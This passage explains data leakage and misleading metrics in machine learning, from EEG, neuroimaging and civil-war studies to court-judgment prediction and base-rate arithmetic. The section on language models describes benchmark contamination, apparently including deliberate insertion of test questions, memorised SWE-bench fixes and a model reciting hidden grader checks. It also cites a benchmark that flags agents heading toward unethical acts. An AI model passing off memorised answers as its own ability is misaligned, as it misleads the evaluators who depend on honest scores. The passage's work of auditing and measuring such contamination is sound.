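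A perfect score can be a sign of this error. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), researchers predicting which engineering students would drop out got an F1 of 1.00 and became suspicious. They found that the inputs included each student's current enrolment status and whether the student had graduated. Without those two inputs, F1 fell to about 0.94.

### The same patients in both sets

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Researchers who try to detect schizophrenia from EEG often have fewer than a hundred participants, so they cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and treat every segment as a case. If they then split the segments at random, nearly everyone in the test set is also in the training set, and the model can get the diagnosis right by matching a test segment to training segments from the same person.

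Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers containing 119 evaluations. They found leakage in 74 evaluations and none in 25, and could not tell for the other 20. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. Because different papers may also differ in other ways, Racz and Csukly ran their own tests on three public datasets, changing only how the data was split. Their models included an ensemble of decision trees and one that used a recent foundation model pretrained on a very large collection of EEG recordings.

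| Dataset | People | Trees, split by segment | Trees, split by person | Foundation model, split by segment | Foundation model, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 84 | 95.4% | 82.3% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| RepOD | 28 | 97.5% | 64.7% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 94.4% | 64.9% | 88.8% | 59.4% |

The tree results are close to what the formula predicts. When nearly every test person is also in the training set, *d* is close to 1, and a model that memorizes its training data scores near 100% however little it has learned about schizophrenia. The overlap inflated the newer model's score by a similar amount.

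Brain scans of Alzheimer's patients raise the same problem, because one scan yields many image slices. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, found only two that met all three of its criteria for credible results. It cites an experiment in which accuracy was 94% when researchers split the data by slice and 66% when they split it by patient.

*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reports a more favourable result, rating 85 of 91 neuroimaging studies (93%) as having a low risk of leakage. Practice may have improved, or the reviewers may have chosen a better set of studies. However, the reviewers judged each study by how it described its methods, and some kinds of leakage are visible only in the code.

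### What the Princeton count includes

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list kept by Kapoor and Narayanan at Princeton, includes 41 reviews that found such errors. As of its last update in May 2024, these reviews covered 30 fields and identified 648 affected papers. A single review of court decision prediction accounts for 156 of those papers, nearly a quarter.

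Fourteen of the 41 reviews found papers that made the basic error of having no train-test split, and seven of those reviews listed no other error.

| Field | Review | Papers reviewed | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations | Heyman and colleagues, 2001 | 15 | 15 |
| Medicine | Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2012 | 71 | 27 |
| Nutrition research | Ivanescu and colleagues, 2016 | not given | 4 |
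| Tractography (mapping nerve fibres) | Poulin and colleagues, 2019 | 4 | 2 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Nakanishi and colleagues, 2020 | not given | 1 |
| Medicine | Akay and colleagues, 2023 | 65 | 27 |
| Medicine | Kwong and colleagues, 2024 | 15 | 3 |

These seven reviews account for 79 papers. The other seven account for 149 more, but they also found other errors, and the list does not give the number of papers for each error.

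Twenty of the reviews state how many papers they examined, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. This is not an estimate for applied machine learning as a whole, because a review enters the list only if it found errors, and researchers tend to investigate fields where they already suspect trouble. Some entries concern a single paper that someone had singled out for criticism. The share of affected papers also varies between reviews, from 15% to 100%.

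The total also depends on how the compilers read each review. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an early version of their paper, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) counted all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 imaging models as affected, whereas the current list counts 16. But most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they probably missed some errors. Still, the list shows that leakage has occurred in many very different fields.

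### Four papers on civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan also did their own re-analysis of civil war prediction. Political scientists had long used logistic regression for this, a simple model that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Several papers then reported far better results from more complex methods, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers published between 2016 and May 2021 and found 124. Fifteen of them predicted civil war and used a train-test split, and 12 of those shared complete code and data. They checked all 12 and found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models were superior. All four appeared in leading political science journals.

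**Muchlinski and colleagues (2016)** trained a random forest and tested it on a separate dataset in which over 95% of the values were missing. Of the 90 inputs, 70 had no values in that dataset. They filled the gaps in the training and test data together, using a program that also had access to the outcomes. The program filled in values typical of peace for peaceful years and values typical of war for war years, which leaked the outcomes into the test set. For the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy, the filled-in values for war and peace did not overlap, although the real ones did. This helped the random forest most, because it can learn that a narrow band of values means peace, while logistic regression can only learn that higher values make war more or less likely.

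**Colaresi and Mahmood (2017)** and **Wang (2019)** have the same error because both reused the training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had published, with missing values already filled in, and split it into new training and test sets. About 17% of the values in that data had originally been missing.

**Kaufman and colleagues (2019)** gave their models inputs that record the outcome. One input flagged the start of a war, and another gave the war's estimated duration, which is blank unless a war began.

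Kapoor and Narayanan first reproduced each result with the error and then corrected the error. The scores in this table are AUCs, except in the last row, which gives accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Paper | Best complex model, with error | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, with error | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
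| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, logistic regression is ahead in two of the four comparisons and level or nearly level in the other two. Wang's small remaining advantage disappears when the models train on the years before 1988 and predict later ones, with the best complex model scoring 0.77 and logistic regression 0.80.

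For the last row of the table, simply predicting the same outcome as the year before is right 97.5% of the time, slightly better than either of Kaufman and colleagues' corrected models. This rule does well because they were in effect predicting whether a war was under way, not whether one would start, and most wars last longer than a year.

The re-analysis shows that these four papers do not support the claim that complex models predict civil war better than simpler ones, but it does not show how predictable civil war is. The corrected figures for Muchlinski and colleagues still rest on a test set made up almost entirely of imputed values, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they do not endorse using it. In one of the other eight papers, the test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for its AUC of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

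None of the four errors was visible in the text of the papers. Other researchers had already published two critiques of the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, who revised their code in response, but the error remained. Kapoor and Narayanan found it by reading the code, which is possible only when authors share it. They propose that authors also fill in a "model info sheet", a list of questions about leakage.

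### Which errors matter most

Filling gaps before the split is not always so harmful. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, introduced five errors one at a time into models for eight datasets and made 600 comparisons with correct versions. Filling 20% of the values with the median of the whole dataset, without using the outcomes, changed the AUC by only −0.1 points on average (counting 0.01 as one point). Rescaling the inputs before the split had no measurable effect either. Three errors that used the test labels or test cases raised it:

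- replacing categories with the average outcome of their members: 2.4 points
- selecting inputs using all labels: 1.9 points
- adding copies of 20% of the test cases to the training set: 1.5 points

These effects are far smaller than those in the EEG and preterm studies. Based on the formula, this is probably because only a fifth of the test cases had copies, and on five of the eight datasets the correct models already had AUCs above 0.95, which left little room for inflation. The copies inflated scores most on the two datasets where the correct models were weakest, by 4.8 and 3.6 points.

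*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports similar experiments on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling and similar steps again made almost no difference, changing AUC by at most 0.005. Picking the best of several models by their test scores added about 0.040. Picking the best of ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, added about 0.045, even though no seed is really better than another. The seed effect disappeared in datasets of about 5,000 cases, but many medical datasets are much smaller. An auditor with limited time should therefore first check whether test labels or test cases influenced the model, and worry less about rescaling. Both experiments used tables of data, so the results may not carry over to images or text.

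### Test questions in the training data of language models

In all of these cases, the researchers controlled the split and could have done it correctly. People testing a commercial language model usually lack this control, because the developer trained it on text that outsiders cannot inspect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways test questions can get into that text. Developers may collect the test files when they gather text from the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may use later training sets that contain similar questions and answers. Some add test questions on purpose to raise their scores. Removing exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases and translations remain.

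SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and AI companies long used it to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on an automated search for memorised answers in one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. In one case, the Google model did so from the task's ID alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because many of its automatic tests rejected correct solutions. The search showed that the models had seen some of the problems, but it did not measure how much this had raised their scores.

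*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tries to measure how much test data models had already seen. Four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants, each received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after they answered. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The paper counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA.

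They then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but this does not prove that it is the weakest of the four, because it might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them. In a rough check based on the published figures, ERNIE correctly answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions that it did not recite, which made up 15% of the total, and 99% of those that it did. Either it is good at such questions, or it had also memorised the ones it did not recite. The recalculated score shows how much of a result lacks support, but measuring the model's ability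 requires new questions.

Changing familiar tasks is one way to get new questions. The researchers also tested Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a finished assistant, on 89 programming tasks. It solved 83.8% of the originals but only 68.0% of versions with altered requirements or starting code. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. A musical task gave more direct evidence of leakage. Its instructions asked for a four-part harmony and did not mention vocal ranges. But when the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks.

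An applied researcher who tests a language model on published judgments or open medical datasets faces the same uncertainty, because the model's training data may include those documents and their outcomes. Splitting the data carefully cannot rule this out, but the researcher can do so by testing the model, without web access, on documents created after the developer collected the training data.

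## Court decision prediction, where a survey and experiments can be compared

The review that added 156 papers to the Princeton list covers court decision prediction. Researchers in this field have counted how many papers share one flaw and run experiments to measure its effect, so each kind of evidence can be used to check the other.

### What the models read

A legal judgment prediction system takes a text about a case and predicts the outcome, such as whether a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The text usually comes from a published judgment. Researchers train the model on the section that states the facts, with the court's ruling as the label, and test it on the facts sections of judgments it has not seen.

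This has the same flaw as predicting hospital deaths from billing codes, because the input does not exist yet when someone needs the prediction. By the time the court writes the facts section, it already knows how it will decide.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why the section is a poor substitute for what people knew before the decision. Each side revises its story in reply to the other, and witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. The court decides which version to believe and leaves out what it considers legally irrelevant. Suppose an employee says her manager dismissed her for reporting a safety problem, while the employer says she was always late. A tribunal that sides with the employer may write a page about her time sheets and a sentence about the safety report. A model can learn to associate long passages about time sheets with lost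 claims. That doesn't help the employee's lawyer, who has both stories and needs to know which one the tribunal will believe.

### What the survey counted

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 English-language papers published between 2014 and August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 used data suitable for forecasting, and seven of those used text. Another three may have used such data, but their datasets were private. One of those three used the value of the claim as an input, which could mean either the sum the claimant first asked for or the sum established during the proceedings. The remaining 156 papers relied on information that did not exist before the decision.

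Many papers in the field report scores above 90%, including 99% for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. Scores on suitable data are much lower.

| Input available before the decision | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Case summaries that the European Court of Human Rights sends to governments | 75% accuracy; 65–68% in a later study |
| Plaintiffs' claims | 67% accuracy |
| Complaints that open a lawsuit | 61% accuracy |
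| Lower-court decisions, German tax appeals | F1 of 0.57 |
| Lower-court decisions, Brazilian appeals | Correlation of 0.37 |
| Lawyers' briefs | Correlation of 0.48 |
| Expert-coded facts about US Supreme Court cases | 70% accuracy; 74% with oral argument added |

The correlations run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, so they are not comparable with the percentages. The highest accuracy among the 12 papers was 79%, in a study that added data such as weather and news trends.

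The survey alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to the facts sections, because the papers cover different courts, some of which are easier to predict since they nearly always decide the same way. Medvedeva and McBride also classified the papers using the papers' descriptions of their data and report no figure for agreement between coders, although it is usually easy to tell whether a text existed before the judgment.

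Part of the problem is that "prediction" in machine learning can mean assigning any label to any item, including an old one. Many of the 156 papers therefore do what they were meant to do, but they become misleading when they add that the system could help legal professionals, as most do.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) restates the survey's finding more strongly, saying that because the judgment text contains the verdict, "the model essentially has access to the answers". Medvedeva and McBride make the narrower claim that most systems read the facts section and some also read the court's reasoning, while the verdict is elsewhere in the same judgment. The stronger version does fit some work. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) reports that one early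 study did not remove passages in which the court's arguments referred to the outcome.

An auditor can search for a verdict in the input and delete it, but if the court's decision influenced which facts the court mentions and how it words them, the auditor has no particular sentence to delete.

### The same cases, before and after judgment

The European Court of Human Rights publishes texts at two stages, which makes a direct test possible. It rejects most applications early but sends about 15–20% to the government concerned, often years before it rules. For each of these "communicated cases", the Court summarises the applicant's account and asks the government questions, for instance whether cramped prison conditions amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. The final judgment describes the same events again.

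Medvedeva and colleagues linked the two texts for each case and trained the same three models on each type of text. The models were a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that here weighted sequences of one to five words, and two neural language models, H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT. Each model classified cases by whether the court found any violation. The researchers trained the models on cases decided before a given year and tested them on that year's 447 to 540 cases. This table gives macro-F1 for two of the three models.

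| Test year | H-BERT, facts from judgment | H-BERT, earlier text | SVM, facts from judgment | SVM, earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

For H-BERT, Medvedeva and McBride quote only the result from 2019, 0.92 against 0.64, the year with the widest gaps. In the three years before, H-BERT's gap was between 0.16 and 0.18. In 2020 it disappeared because the model given the judgments suddenly did badly, correctly classifying 92% of the cases without a violation but only 38% of those with one. Medvedeva and colleagues looked at text length, vocabulary, the mix of countries and the court's policies, found no explanation, and called the year an anomaly. Over all five years, H-BERT's average gap is about 0.15, which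 is still large but roughly half the one usually quoted.

The forecasts from the earlier texts were also weak in absolute terms. In 2020, the three forecasting models were right in 60–65% of the test cases, less often than the 67% they would have reached by always answering "violation". The models had trained on equal numbers of each outcome, which tends to lower accuracy when one outcome is more common. Their macro-F1 was well above the 0.40 that the constant answer would get.

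The facts in the judgments worked much better than the earlier texts, and Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. Length does not explain the difference, because when they trimmed the judgments' facts, which were slightly longer on average, to match the earlier texts, the SVM's scores for 2018 to 2020 barely fell, and the 2019 score rose. H-BERT's result also fits their conclusion. It scored 0.92 after reading at most the first eight paragraphs of facts, which usually concern the procedure and the applicant rather than the alleged violation. This suggests that the model picked up something other than the merits of the case.

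Communicated cases also give only the applicant's side, while judgments reflect an investigation and the government's reply. Switching from judgments to communicated cases therefore removed both hindsight and legitimate information, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to buy a forecasting tool, since neither would be available when the forecast is needed, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether researchers can remove the hindsight from judgments and keep using them.

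### Removing the giveaway phrases

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried such a clean-up on the UK Employment Tribunal, whose claim forms and employers' replies are largely closed to researchers. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. The models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), rather than the judgments themselves. A language model had written this text under instructions meant to keep the outcome out. The models had to label each claim as won, lost or "other" (for instance, when the tribunal had postponed its decision). A language model labelled the training claims, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims.

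Some claims still revealed the outcome despite the instructions. At least one of two legal experts noticed revealing language in 289 of the test claims (26%), and nearly all the standard classifiers scored higher on those claims than on the rest.

To see what the phrases contributed, Watson and colleagues used a simple model that weighs 5,000 three-word phrases. They asked the language model DeepSeek to pick out the phrases that could disclose a result, such as "claimant failed to", and it chose 200 (4%). The macro-F1 scale here runs from 0 to 100.

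| Version of the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained and tested with the 200 giveaway phrases only | 56.1 |
| Trained with all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.9 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 | 61.6 |

The model reached most of its full score with the 200 phrases alone, yet it lost less than one point when trained without the giveaway phrases. For comparison, always answering "lost" would score only about 22 if the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection, and two law PhD students who specialise in employment law scored about 51 on the same summaries. Watson and colleagues conclude that models rely on shortcuts when these are available but can extract "genuine legal signals" when they aren't, and that researchers can use published judgments if they audit them for leaks.

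### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Changing the text lowered H-BERT's score by between 0.16 and 0.28 in four out of five years, while deleting the giveaway phrases lowered the score of Watson's model by 0.0065 on the same scale. Both results can be right because the interventions are very different.

Even with 200 phrases deleted, the text was still written after the decision, so the facts it emphasizes may reflect the outcome. In the example of the dismissed employee, a filter could remove "claimant failed to" and the summary would still be mostly about time sheets. The retrained model may have recovered its score by using legitimate information, as Watson and colleagues believe, or by using subtler traces of the outcome, and we can't tell which from the score.

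The list of phrases is also unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked 30 of DeepSeek's classifications and agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some phrases on the list are probably harmless. "Unauthorised deduction from", one of the strongest signs of a win, looks like part of the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages, which a worker could write on the form before any hearing. If so, the score of 56.1 partly reflects differences in how often each type of claim succeeds. Any phrases that DeepSeek wrongly classified as harmless would have left real leaks in the retrained model.

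Watson and colleagues explain that the earlier texts from the European court may lack legally relevant information. This is true and would account for some of the 2021 gap, but nobody has measured how much.

The starting points also differ. The tribunal summaries were short and already filtered, and the score on them was 0.62, far below the 0.92 that H-BERT reached on facts taken directly from judgments. The scores are not strictly comparable, because one task had two possible outcomes and the other had three, but the tribunal score probably had less inflation left to remove.

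The tribunal experiment therefore gives weak support for using cleaned judgments as test data. A better test would compare three inputs for the same claims: the judgment's facts, the cleaned version, and both parties' filings from before the hearing. The filings would include both sides' accounts without hindsight. Using judgments for training is less concerning. Medvedeva and McBride accept that training on them may even improve a model, provided that it is tested only on texts from before the decision.

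### Forecasts tested on later cases

US courts publish more of what the parties file, and two recent studies used this to test real forecasts. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on US Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. The model used information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument, and had to make its prediction when the argument ended. It correctly predicted 82% of case outcomes and 74% of the justices' individual votes.

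These figures need a baseline, because the Supreme Court mostly takes cases to overturn them. Always answering "reverse" would have been right in 73% of cases and on 65% of votes. The test term had only 56 cases, and the model got five more of them right than this baseline. It correctly predicted seven of the 15 decisions that the court affirmed, but wrongly predicted that the court would affirm two of the 41 it reversed. If the model and always answering "reverse" were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. The vote-level result uses more data (501 votes), but votes in the same case are not independent. Stiglitz also urges caution about the number of cases and is publishing live forecasts for the following term.

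The dates rule out the flaw that the survey found, because no input came from the court's opinions. The one remaining route for leakage is through the other language models that extracted the case features from the filings. If any of them had been trained on text from after the rulings, the features could contain hints about those rulings. A reviewer would want to know the models' training cut-off dates.

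In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) ran a similar test on general-purpose models. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025 and since overtaken, to forecast every argued case of the 2025 term. They found that the usual metrics overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case, and the models predicted ideological splits in cases that the court then settled on narrow technical grounds.

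*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) studies more typical litigation than Supreme Court cases, using 102,721 civil suits from state and federal courts in 12 US states. At every filing, the model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record by then. After training on the earliest 80% of cases, it was right at 61% of filings in the remaining cases, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. A simpler version that used only basic details, such as the area of law and the types of party, reached 58%. After adjusting for the fact that hard cases last longer, Lera and colleagues found that forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on.

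### Claims that a tool is fit for legal use

A claim that a tool can help lawyers anticipate rulings is about cases that are still open. A score on the facts sections of finished judgments, however high, is not outcome evidence for that claim. It can support the more modest claim that the model classifies finished judgments correctly, which may be useful for studying how a court reasons.

Medvedeva and McBride describe a public system with this mismatch. ADELE, an academic project, has a website where people can enter their own claims in Italian or Bulgarian VAT disputes and receive a prediction, but its developers had not trained or evaluated the system on claims written by users.

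Medvedeva and McBride propose that developers say who will use the system and at what stage, and then test it on the documents that person would have. Someone considering an application to the European Court of Human Rights would have their own account of events, probably in their own language, because the court's summary does not exist yet. A law firm might have its written submissions. The most dependable test is to record forecasts for pending cases and compare them with the rulings once they are issued. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, presents a website that publishes such forecasts for the European court next to its decisions.

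A sound forecast can still be a poor basis for legal work. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, warns that JURI SAYS relies on a partial account of what the judges considered, and that such forecasts may lead lawyers to plan around things other than the legal merits. A claim that forecasts help lawyers implies that lawyers give better advice with a forecast than without one, but none of the studies above measured this.

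The case for letting judges use these tools is weaker still. Past rulings are only a proxy for what the law requires, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues would allow a well-tested system to point out common errors in a brief, as suggestions the attorney can ignore, but not to make decisions or give final recommendations to the decision-maker. Medvedeva and McBride also oppose use by judges, and know of no system whose explanations are grounded in law, concern future judgments and have been checked for sound reasoning.

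The civil-suit study suggests a claim that the developer of a tool for lawyers and litigants could defend. When Lera and colleagues' model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time, but only about one filing in 20 received a probability that high. A tool that gave forecasts only in those cases would be far less impressive to advertise than one with "99% accuracy", but much safer to rely on.

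## The arithmetic of rare cases

Even a test free of leakage and hindsight can mislead, because the cases that matter are often rare. Suppose the court in the invented example now has a test set of 10,000 judgments, 100 of which identify a private party. Its classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a party | 90 | 10 | 100 |
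| Identifies nobody | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier classifies 9,495 judgments correctly, so its accuracy is 94.95%. A program that never flags anything classifies 9,900 correctly, or 99%, but lets all 100 identifying judgments go online.

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

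At a base rate of 1%, sensitivity has a weight of only 1% in the accuracy score. If the classifier stopped finding identifying judgments, its accuracy would fall only to 94.05%. Compared with the program that never flags, the classifier gets one more answer right for each true positive and one fewer for each false positive, so it has higher accuracy only if more than half of its flags are right.

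### Precision and the base rate

Only 90 of the classifier's 585 flags are right, a precision of 15.4%. To see where this comes from, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Of all cases, a share *s* × *b* are positive and flagged, and a share (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*) are negative and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 15.4%

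The same result is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flagged case is positive equal the odds before the test, *b* / (1 − *b*), times *s* / (1 − *c*), which is 18 here. With one positive for every 99 negatives, the odds become 18 to 99. On a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative cases, they become 18 to 1.

| Base rate | Precision of the same classifier |
|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 94.7% |
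| 10% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

Better sensitivity would hardly help, because precision would rise only to 16.8% even if the classifier found all 100 identifying judgments. For half of its flags to be correct, the team would have to raise specificity from 95% to about 99.1%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows the drop with real models. Its balanced test set contains 1,000 sequences of actions by AI agents, half of which lead up to an unethical act, and a model has to predict which ones from the earlier steps. Google's Gemma3-27B reached an F1 of 0.839. At a base rate of 8%, its precision would be 0.349, so about two in three of its warnings would be false. The 8% is the share of malicious requests among real user queries, which the researchers used because they had no figure for how often agents themselves misbehave. Two smaller models scored about 0.667, which a program would get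 on a balanced set by flagging everything. On the court's 10,000 judgments, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.02.

The base rate can also change which system a buyer should prefer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of detectors. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector's precision is 56.5% and the ensemble's is 12.8%. The ensemble's precision is lower because it raises false alarms 9.4 times as often but, by the formula above, finds only about 6% more of the synthetic images.

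Balanced test sets have a legitimate use, since collecting extra positive cases is the most efficient way to measure sensitivity. But researchers then have to recalculate precision for the real base rate, and they need many negative cases to do that accurately. With 5 false alarms among 100 negatives, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier's precision could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Researchers who balance a dataset by copying rare cases before splitting it into training and test sets also introduce leakage.

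Ignoring the base rate is an old mistake. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least partly unsuitable performance measures in more than half. In 10%, it found that the authors had misread their results by ignoring how rare attacks are.

### Other single-number scores

F1 depends on which class counts as positive, as it did in the smaller test set, but the effect is larger when one class is rare. If the court's team counts harmless judgments as positive, F1 rises from 26.3% to 97.4%, although the classifier makes the same mistakes. A reader should check that "positive" means the violation or the person at risk.

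Macro-F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient stay the same whichever class counts as positive. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the classifier's flags and the true labels:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for no relationship.

| Score | Never flags, 1% positive | Court's classifier, 1% positive | Court's classifier, balanced set |
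|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.95% | 92.5% |
| F1, identifying judgments positive | 0% | 26.3% | 92.3% |
| Macro-F1 | 49.7% | 61.8% | 92.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 (by convention) | 0.36 | 0.85 |

All three measures give a poor score to the program that never flags anyone. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be high even when most flags are wrong. Macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient do fall with false alarms, but neither shows whether the classifier missed 10 people or 50. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of their criteria. A wrong set of probabilities can get a better F1 score than the correct one, and F1 mixes statistical performance with usefulness without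 properly accounting for the consequences of errors.

### ROC and precision-recall areas

Most classifiers give each case a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to flag it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC reported in the earlier re-analyses, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and the area under it is roughly the average of the precision values at thresholds set to each positive case's score. Random guessing gives an ROC area of 0.5 at any base rate, but a precision-recall area equal to the base rate, which is 0.01 here.

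The common advice is to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when positives are rare, because an ROC curve can look good even when most alarms are false. The court's 495 false alarms outnumber its true alarms by more than five to one, but its false-positive rate is only 5%.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this advice in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that the ROC area is 1 minus the false-positive rate averaged over thresholds set at each positive case's score. The precision-recall area has the same form, but its formula divides each false-positive rate by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold and multiplies the average by the share of negatives. At the court's threshold, this gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.0585, the same 15.4% precision as before. Few cases score above a high threshold, so the division gives extra weight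 to errors at the top of the ranking. They conclude that the choice between the areas should depend on which errors matter, not on class imbalance.

Suppose a model ranks a negative case just above a positive one. The court's test set has 100 × 9,900 pairs of a positive and a negative case, so swapping the two raises the ROC area by 1/990,000 wherever they are in the ranking. The same swap raises the precision-recall area, calculated as average precision, by 0.005 if the pair is at the very top. If the positive case is the 90th found, at rank 585, the increase is about 0.0000026, some 1,900 times less.

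McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher-ranked mistake always raises average precision more than correcting a lower-ranked one, but there are exceptions. Suppose a model ranks ten negatives first, then a positive, a negative and a positive. Moving the second positive up one place raises average precision from 0.122 to 0.129, while moving the first up one place raises it only to 0.127. The rule holds where precision falls down the list, as it usually does for a useful model.

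Their other main claim concerns fairness. If positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the high scores come mostly from the group with the higher base rate, and tuning a model for precision-recall area mainly improves it for that group. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right for the group with the lower base rate and that this base rate approaches zero.

They tested the claim on artificial data for two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%, by adjusting a ranking step by step to increase one area or the other. Optimising the precision-recall area favoured the group with more positives. In the more realistic version, which chose among random reshufflings, the ranking got worse for the group with the 1% base rate. That version had only 100 cases per group, so this group would have had about one positive case in each of the 20 datasets.

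The results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four datasets common in fairness research and compared groups by sex and by race. When the groups had similar base rates, the results were mixed. The bias towards the group with more positives grew with the difference in base rates (a rank correlation of 0.905), but this correlation is based on just eight comparisons.

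They recommend the ROC area when nobody knows yet how serious each kind of error will be, when misses are especially serious, as in cancer screening, or when several groups must benefit fairly. They reserve the precision-recall area for uses such as choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests, where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern. They found 424 papers that repeat the common advice. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

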